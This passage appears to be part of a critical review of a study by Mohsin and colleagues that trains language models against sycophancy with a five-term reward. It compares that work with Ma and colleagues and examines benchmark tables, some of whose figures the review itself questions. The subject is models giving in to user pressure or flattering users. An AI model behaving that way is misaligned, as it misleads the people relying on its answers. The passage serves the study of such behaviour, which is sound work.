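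The argument is sound for a reward model with that bias, but it doesn't apply to single scores in general. A program that compares the answer with a reference also returns one number, and it separates the two answers. Mohsin and colleagues also say that their reward guarantees different totals whenever at least one term differs. This isn't true of a sum, because differences in separate terms can cancel, and they nearly do on subjective questions where the passage supports the user.

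A single score can also work in practice. The correctness reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* did, and it also raised accuracy under pressure by 17 points. That reward needs reference answers, which the five-term reward doesn't, but its success means that a fall in sycophancy after five-term training doesn't prove that five terms were necessary.

The most useful control would need no new data and would reward each completion only with entailment minus contradiction, $e - c$, measured against the baseline. If it worked as well as the five-term reward, the contrastive dataset would account for most of the improvement. A second control could skip RL and train the model to write its baseline answer when it sees the pressured prompt, much as Irpan and colleagues did. This is a serious competitor because supervised training was the strongest and least resource-intensive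 method in the Cornell comparison.

### Resistance and responsiveness together

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that sycophancy combines two "orthogonal" deficits, giving in to pressure and ignoring evidence, and that their training reduced both. They base the claim about ignoring evidence on CFS and PACF, the two metrics with conflicting definitions.

Stance consistency gives them better support. Because the two baselines in each group contradict each other, a model can match both only by following the passage. Llama-3.1's consistency on opinion questions rose from 0.897 to 0.958 where the passage opposes the user, and from 0.941 to 0.973 where it supports the user. This reasoning holds only if the model's answers are compared with the stored baselines. If they were compared with the trained model's own new answers, a model that ignored every passage would score a perfect 1.

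Independent work by Ma and colleagues gives reasons for doubt. They trained four models on a mixture of examples that taught resistance to objections and examples that taught acceptance of evidence. On EX-FEVER, training Llama-3.1 only to resist had severely impaired its ability to accept corrections, and the mixture largely restored it. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still did not improve together.

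They also looked inside the models before this training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they listed the 50 neurons most involved in giving in and the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. Between 32 and 45 neurons appeared on both lists. The average changes in activation that accompany the two behaviours also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine between 0.40 and 0.84, where 0 would mean unrelated. So "orthogonal" is a poor description of how the two behaviours relate in these models. A reward might still teach a model to separate them, but developers shouldn't expect that to be easy.

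The two experiments also differ in when the model sees the evidence. Ma and colleagues supply it after the model has answered, while Mohsin and colleagues put the passage in the prompt from the start. High stance consistency in the second experiment is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether a model would revise its answer in the first.

### Transfer to other forms of pressure

The best result comes from SycophancyEval, a public benchmark from 2023. One part tests whether the model goes along with a wrong answer suggested alongside a factual question. The training data contained no such prompts, and the benchmark wasn't built around the five reward terms.

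| Model | Sycophancy with a wrong suggestion, before | After | Feedback gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.715 | 0.550 | 0.005 | −0.018 |
| Llama-3 | 0.781 | 0.612 | 0.093 | 0.031 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.803 | 0.641 | 0.114 | 0.047 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.694 | 0.531 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models. Llama-3.1 gave in on 110 of 200 questions after training, down from 143, a drop too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The trained models still gave in more than half of the time.

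The figures for the other models need checking. With 200 questions, every rate should be a multiple of 0.005, but none of those eight rates is. Mohsin and colleagues may have excluded some questions or averaged several answers to each. The five drops are also surprisingly similar. Even if training had the same effect on every model, separate samples of 200 questions would produce drops with a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points, but the reported drops have a standard deviation of 0.4. Using the same questions for every model could reduce the variation, but five different models would not usually agree so closely.

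A model could also score better here by contradicting users more often, since Mohsin and colleagues report results only for wrong suggestions. This is less likely than in the one-sided experiments, because half of the training prompts had a passage that supported the user.

The other two parts of the benchmark add less evidence. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", Llama-3.1 never gave in before or after training, and the other four models improved by 1 to 4 points. The Llama-3.1 result is hard to reconcile with that of Ma and colleagues, whose untrained Llama-3.1 abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers on average. Their user also named a wrong answer, which is stronger pressure, but such a large difference suggests that the two evaluations count a change of answer differently.

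The feedback gap measures how much more favourably a model reviews a text when the user claims it as their own. It shrank in four models. In Llama-3.1 it went from almost zero to −0.018, so the model became slightly harsher on texts the user claimed. Mohsin and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the ideal gap is zero.

They also wrote 200 prompts in which the pressure is part of the user's story rather than an announcement of rank. A professor has told the user something, or everyone in the department agrees, or the user has defended a view for years. These are Llama-3.1's results before and after training:

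| Pressure | Factual consistency | Opinion consistency | Opinion PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority within the story | 0.961 → 0.978 | 0.921 → 0.954 | 0.0724 → 0.0487 |
| Social consensus | 0.947 → 0.971 | 0.908 → 0.941 | 0.0831 → 0.0614 |
| Emotional investment | 0.954 → 0.973 | 0.934 → 0.931 | 0.0698 → 0.0706 |

Every condition improved except emotional investment on opinion questions. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that emotional appeals lack the authority words that $R_p$ targets. But $R_p$ only compares the answer with the baseline, and on factual questions the emotional prompts improved about as much as the others. If the three kinds of pressure are equally common, each cell covers only about 33 prompts, so a single answer changes the result by about 3 points. Noise may therefore explain the failure and some of the improvements.

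In their conclusion, Mohsin and colleagues report one more test, ELEPHANT, which measures how far models protect a user's self-image when giving advice. Undue validation and indirectness fell by 11 to 18 points, but two other faults didn't improve, namely accepting the user's framing of a problem and siding with whoever describes a moral conflict. The researchers explain that correcting these faults requires a model to challenge the premise of a question, which their reward didn't train it to do. That makes sense, since every training prompt came with a passage that determined the correct answer. But they give no table for ELEPHANT, so readers can't tell how many models or questions these figures cover.
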